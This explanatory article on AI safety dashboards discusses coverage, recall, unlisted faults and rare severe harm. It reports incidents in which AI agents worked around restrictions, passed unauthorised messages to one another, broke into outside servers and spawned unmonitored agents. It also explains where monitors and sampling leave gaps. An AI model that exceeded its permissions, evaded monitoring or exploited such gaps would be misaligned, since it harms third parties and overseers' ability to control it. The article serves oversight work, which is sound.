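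The share of unsafe responses that reach the dashboard is:

share shown = share scored × share with a listed fault × recall × share confirmed

Suppose an AI system produces 100 unsafe responses a day. The operator scores 80% of them and has a risk category for 70% of those. If the monitor then flags 90% of the responses that remain and reviewers confirm 80% of the flagged ones, the dashboard shows about 40 unsafe responses a day (100 × 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.80). A tester who measured only the monitor's recall would report 90%. If a software error later reduces the share scored to 60%, the daily count falls to about 30, which looks like an improvement on the chart even though the system still produces 100 unsafe responses a day.

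### What dashboards do well

Dashboards are good at detecting large, sudden changes. The simple drift detector in Sandoval and Topcu's experiment detected all 100 changes they introduced, without a false alarm. Ordinary technical measures can also lead staff to a safety problem. Late on 4 July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation overloaded an internal server that supplied software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, an alert about the server the next day led staff to investigate. They found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it nine days earlier.

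Raters can also find more examples of a fault that people already recognise. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents flagged every case employees had separately reported, and found others. Employees tend to report what is easy to notice, so catching the cases they reported was a fairly easy test.

A dashboard can also compare versions of a model, provided the operator uses the same rater on similar traffic. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), raters looked for problems in ChatGPT conversations and grouped what they found. The groups reproduced differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 that OpenAI already knew about. For instance, GPT-5 made fewer untrue statements than GPT-4o but had more problems with tone. The result supports the method but didn't reveal anything new about the models.

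A dashboard that links each score to the stored record also helps staff trace a case to its origin. OpenAI used such records to trace the agents' habit of leaving messages for one another to a training task on 12 May, when an agent left a note asking for a missing file. The investigators needed the text of the note, which a chart alone could not have shown.

### Activity that nobody scores

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the monitor had run for five months and examined tens of millions of agent runs. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 conversations raised moderate alerts, many of them in tests where staff tried to provoke misbehaviour.

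Four months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in began in cybersecurity evaluations, where these monitors were not running. OpenAI says its monitoring of reasoning traces had focused on internal coding, not research work such as training and evaluation. Staff noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the break-in ended and three days after Hugging Face had disclosed it. In the later replay, the current monitors raised an alert more than a day before the breach.

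The March figures and the July incident are consistent because they concern different activities. By the rule of three, a clean record over tens of millions of coding runs puts a very low upper limit on the rate of severe cases that the monitor can recognise in those runs, but no limit on the rate in evaluations. If coding made up 60% of what a company's agents do, monitoring 99.9% of coding would cover only 59.9% of their activity.

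Anthropic disclosed a longer gap in August 2026, in a risk report on its own models. Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that these classifiers did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where outside contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of flags.

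A chart of flags from these platforms would have shown zero every day for eleven months, whether or not anyone had misused the models. The long run of zeros would itself have been a warning sign, because even a classifier that wrongly flagged only one harmless exchange in 100,000 would have raised about 1,300 flags in that time.

Anthropic had kept the conversations, so it could score them later. It had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the contractors had written, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had written 757 of these. Another 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tested the models with harmful requests. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 transcripts from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

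This is fairly reassuring about the flagged conversations, but reading them can't show how many harmful ones Claude Sonnet 5 missed. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It still raised its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low", and wrote that the discovery suggests an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

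Coverage can also be partial. The blog post thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes Anthropic's description of how it scored stored records of its own staff's use of Claude. The shares varied widely:

| Internal activity | Share scored |
|---|---:|
| Responses with extended reasoning, from the most common agent software | 100% |
| Requests and responses in common coding software where a tool call might have a significant effect | 25% |
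| Other responses with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% |
| All traffic, as an additional sample | 0.02%, not consistently |
| Some uses other than coding | None, though Anthropic logs most of them |

Even the first row leaves out a minority of internal users. At a sampling rate of 0.2%, a single harmful step has a one in 500 chance of being sampled, and about 1,500 such steps would have to occur before the sample had a 95% chance of containing one. A long run includes many calls to the model, so the sample will often contain part of it, but a rater that sees one call in 500 may not be able to tell what the whole run is doing.

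Scoring a response doesn't mean a person will see it. Anthropic filters the flags a second time and has researchers read about 50 runs a week. According to thezvi, the second filter reduced false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two tests it also removed most of the correct detections. A second filter may still be reasonable for an operator with few reviewers, as long as the dashboard shows recall after both filters and not just the first.

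An Anthropic employee whose use of AI was not monitored gave an agent an open-ended task in a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started further agents, which ran without permission checks or monitoring. Staff noticed only because an agent deleted other people's jobs, apparently by accident. Anthropic also learned of its first three break-ins, which happened during cybersecurity tests, only when it searched old records after the OpenAI incident. thezvi therefore doubts Anthropic's argument that its monitors would notice if its models behaved very badly.

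The obvious remedy is to score more, and both companies are doing so. OpenAI aims to monitor all work in which a model has access to tools. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has extended its scoring of stored records to most other internal use of its frontier models as agents. The company is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protection.

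An operator can't calculate coverage from the monitor's log alone, because the log omits unmonitored activity. The total has to come from an independent record, such as the bill for computing time. If the bill shows 1,000,000 model responses and the monitor scored 930,000, the dashboard should show the other 70,000 as "not scored". Someone then has to find out where they came from.

The operator should also test that the monitor is working in each part of the system. A harmful test message sent through the contractor platforms every morning would have revealed Anthropic's gap on the first day. OpenAI plans to use similar automated tests to check that its controls still work. False alarms provide a similar check without extra tests. In a service with 50,000 responses a day, a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of safe responses should raise about 500 flags a day, so a day without any flags almost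 certainly means that the monitor has stopped.

Even if a small random sample of everything else rarely catches a fault in time, the operator can use it to estimate the total number of faults, as with the earlier 5% sample of unflagged responses. But a sample of any size provides no information about activity that had no chance of being selected. thezvi similarly argues that no kind of activity should be completely exempt from checks, even if nobody can think of a way it could be dangerous.

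### Faults that nobody listed

Most raters look only for the faults on a list. A dashboard based on ShieldGemma's six types of harm, for example, could have shown a perfect score on the day the dental practice lost its records. Before May 2026, few operators would have had a category for agents leaving messages for one another on a software server. OpenAI could count such messages in its old traces only after it knew what to look for.

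Sheahan tested a way to find faults without listing them first. It starts from the assumption that people react when a model lets them down, even if they don't say what went wrong. The method has four steps:

1. Raters search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood got worse. They use only conversations from users whose settings allow this.
2. For each one, a rater considers whether ChatGPT did something wrong that could have caused the change.
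3. The rater describes the problem, quotes the evidence and gives it a severity score from 0 to 7.
4. Software groups similar problems, so that staff can see which ones recur.

In one conversation, a user made an ambiguous request for an Excel macro to delete certain data. ChatGPT wrote a macro that deleted entire rows, without asking what the user meant or suggesting a backup, and the user lost all their data. In another, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to work in the background, which it could not do, while the user waited for hours. It also ended eight replies in a row with the same offer instead of doing the next step. A rater that scored one reply at a time would probably have found nothing wrong with any of those eight.

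Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's published rules for its models. This helps staff decide where to look, but checking only those conversations would miss most violations. Suppose the user's mood worsens in 5% of conversations, and 4% of those contain a violation, compared with 2% of the others. Conversations with both a worsening mood and a violation would make up 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.2% of the total, and other conversations with a violation would make up 0.95 × 0.02 = 1.9%, so the search would cover only about a tenth of the violations.

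It would also miss harm that the user doesn't notice, as at the dental practice, or doesn't mind, as when the AI gives good help with a plan to hurt someone else. In Sheahan's example, ChatGPT polished a message asking another person for a gift card, which could have been part of a scam. The raters found it only because the message sounded distressed, which Sheahan calls a fortunate catch.

More capable raters did better at this task. On a test set with expert labels, GPT-5 had a higher F1 than the older OpenAI o3, which did better than o1. Problems were more common in this set than in real conversations, so precision would be lower in operation.

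Operators can combine this method with open-ended reading of a random sample, which doesn't depend on anyone's mood. Reviewers read some responses without a list of faults and write down anything they can't explain. If they find 20 real faults and the dashboard has categories for 14 of them, it covers about 70% of faults, although a sample of 20 leaves a range from roughly 46% to 88%. The operator can then add the missing categories and rescore stored responses to see when each fault began. The count for a new category will jump on the day it is added, so the chart needs a note explaining the jump.

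### Rare and severe harm

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's oil refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. An independent panel led by James Baker examined BP's American refineries and reported in January 2007 that the company had wrongly treated improving injury rates as a sign of acceptable process safety, which means keeping flammable and toxic substances under control. Injury rates mostly reflect common accidents such as falls and cuts. Better handrails prevent falls, but they don't make workers less likely to overfill a tower with fuel, as happened in Texas City.

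The total number of failures on an AI dashboard can fall while the expected loss rises. Suppose an AI office assistant fails 100 times a day, with 98 failures costing a customer €100 each and two costing €100,000 each. A new version halves the minor failures to 49 but doubles the severe ones to four. The total falls from 100 to 53, while the expected daily loss rises from €209,800 to €404,900.

OpenAI reviewed the training of the model that did most of the work in the Hugging Face incident. During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, became much more common. A chart of only the overall rate would not have shown this increase.

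The comparison with Texas City is limited because an agent's minor and severe faults may both result from the same tendency, whereas a fall from a ladder has little to do with an explosion. In March, OpenAI described its coding agents as overly eager to work around restrictions to reach a user's goal. The agents in July did the same on a much larger scale. The moderate alerts in March were therefore a reasonable guide to the kind of harm that might follow, but not to its severity.

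Minor events are most informative when they show that a safeguard has failed. After the Texas City refinery explosion, the American oil industry adopted standard indicators that count major accidents, small leaks and the times a safety system had to activate. An operator of AI agents could similarly count each time an agent reaches a network that should be closed to it, a monitor stops working or an important alert stays unresolved.

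Such a count would have given OpenAI clear warnings before the break-in. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool detected a scan of the research network. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation, but the people on call advised that the evaluation could continue. After discovering on 5 July that agents had taken over the server, OpenAI took it offline and fixed the known weaknesses. It resumed the evaluations on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not yet understand how important the messages between agents were.

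Rare harm also tends to occur under particular conditions, which an average over all traffic hides. In the evaluation at the centre of the incident, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These were 22% of the tasks but 93% of those the agents discussed in their messages, so an unsolved task was almost 50 times as likely to come up as one that a model had solved. Agents that could work for longer were also more likely to take part.

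Operators can use such findings to design tests that deliberately create the dangerous situation in an isolated environment. For the office assistant, this could mean requests that it can't complete with the permissions it has. OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task. In early results, the instructions and software that customers use could reduce this rate to less than 1% of its level under the simpler research setup. A dashboard would need a very long time to collect enough cases for such a comparison, and those cases would be real attacks. The test result applies only to situations like those in the test.

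### Pressure on the figures

A figure becomes less informative when people have a reason to improve it, which economists call Goodhart's law. Suppose the office assistant's operator pays staff a bonus for reducing flags. Raising the threshold, as in an earlier example, would cut flags by about 90%, but the monitor would miss four times as many unsafe responses. Staff could also earn the bonus by classifying critical cases as moderate, or by launching a risky new feature without connecting it to the monitor. They could do any of this honestly, because each decision may have a sensible justification, such as the reviewers' workload.

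Training a model on a monitor's scores can have a similar effect, which is why OpenAI keeps flags out of its models' rewards.

Changing a definition can also change what a reported result means. Anthropic has a threshold for models that could contribute to new kinds of biological or chemical weapons. The Next Web reports that the threshold used to cover models that can "significantly help" dangerous groups, and now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic says its models may give such groups significant help but do not meet the new threshold. The new wording may well measure the danger better, but a reader who sees only "threshold not crossed" would not know that the result might have been different under the old wording.

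Anthropic has also published results that reflect badly on it. It raised its overall estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", even though it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". Senior staff disagreed about the change.

An operator can reduce the pressure by giving control of thresholds and categories to people whose pay and deadlines don't depend on the results. These people can also keep a set of planted cases hidden from the team running the monitor. If flags and recall on the planted cases both fall, the drop in flags probably doesn't reflect a real improvement. When a definition changes, the dashboard should show the figure under both the old and new definitions for a while.

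Outside reviewers can check the figures against records that the dashboard leaves out. After the July incident, OpenAI let three people from METR and Redwood Research work at its offices for a total of six days. In their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. Six days is short for an incident of this size, but the investigators could form their own view of the agents' behaviour instead of relying on OpenAI's summary.

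Anthropic had one of its own models, Claude Mythos 5, review a draft of its risk report, with access to internal messages, documents and code. The model wrote that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports", and Anthropic published the criticism and called it fair. This was a useful check, but a model from the same company may share the weaknesses of the models it assesses. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, can demand an external review of these reports but had not done so.

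### Monitoring practice and legal duties

Operators have few established methods to follow. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reviews 87 papers and draws on three workshops with about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies. It describes best practices, validated methods and common terminology for monitoring as "nascent". Workshop participants repeatedly asked for more guidance, for example on field studies and incident monitoring.

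The publication, NIST AI 800-4, divides monitoring into six categories:

| Category | Question |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? |
| Operations | Does it provide a consistent service? |
| Human factors | Is it transparent and of high quality for the people who use it? |
| Security | Is it protected against attacks and misuse? |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant rules? |
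| Large-scale impacts | Does it help people to flourish? |

Ratings for risk, confidence, evidence and coherence mostly belong to the first category and partly overlap with security. An operator could have excellent ratings on all four and still not know whether dental practice staff have stopped checking the agent's work, which is a human factors question.

Rao and colleagues also list unsolved problems, including how to detect drift, keep logs across many connected systems and recognise deceptive behaviour. Companies share little information about incidents, so one operator seldom learns from another's failures. How often to monitor and how much to rely on automated raters are still open questions. The publication collects experts' views and existing research but does not test any methods. Its workshops took place in spring 2025, more than a year before the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic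 became public.

The European Union's AI Act makes some monitoring compulsory, most strictly for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications or decide who can get a loan. The provider of such a system must collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime and report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning about them. Businesses that use the system must monitor it according to the provider's instructions and keep any logs they control for at least six months.

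These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own EU safety rules. Even then, the rules might not cover an office assistant that manages a dental practice's files. The Act sets no minimum for a monitor's recall or for the share of activity it scores, so an operator could meet its duty to monitor and still have large gaps in its monitoring.

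Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has placed separate duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, including reporting serious incidents. But The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the reporting rules may not cover the model that did most of the work in the July breach. It was an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the Act mainly regulates what companies put on the market.

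Legislators can also ask companies directly. US congressman Greg Casar's office asked Anthropic whether it could now confirm that the three incidents it had found in 141,006 runs were the only ones. Anthropic found a fourth incident outside those runs.

### Safety claims and the evidence they need

The table lists claims an operator might base on a dashboard, what the dashboard contributes to each, and what else the operator would need.

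| Claim | What the dashboard contributes | Evidence needed beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| "We monitor all our agents" | The number of responses scored | A total from an independent record, and regular test messages in every part of the system |
| "There were no critical incidents this month" | The number of confirmed critical flags | Coverage, recall on planted critical cases, and human review of a random sample of unflagged responses |
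| "Fewer than 0.02% of responses are unsafe" | The share of responses flagged | Human labels for a large random sample, with an estimate of how many faults the reviewers miss |
| "The new version is safer" | Scores for both versions from the same rater | Human labels for each version on the same mix of tasks, with severe faults counted separately |
| "We know how our agent fails" | Trends for the listed faults | Open-ended reading of random responses, user complaints, and searches for faults that have no category |
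| "The traces show us what the agent is planning" | Coherence ratings and the share of missing traces | Tests of faithfulness for the current model, since monitorability can decline between versions |
| "We would stop an agent that got out of control" | Past alerts and detection delays | Unannounced drills that measure the time until the agent has actually stopped, including at night |
| "The agent can't cause a disaster" | Very little | Strict limits on what the agent can access, tests of those limits in isolation, and an outside review |
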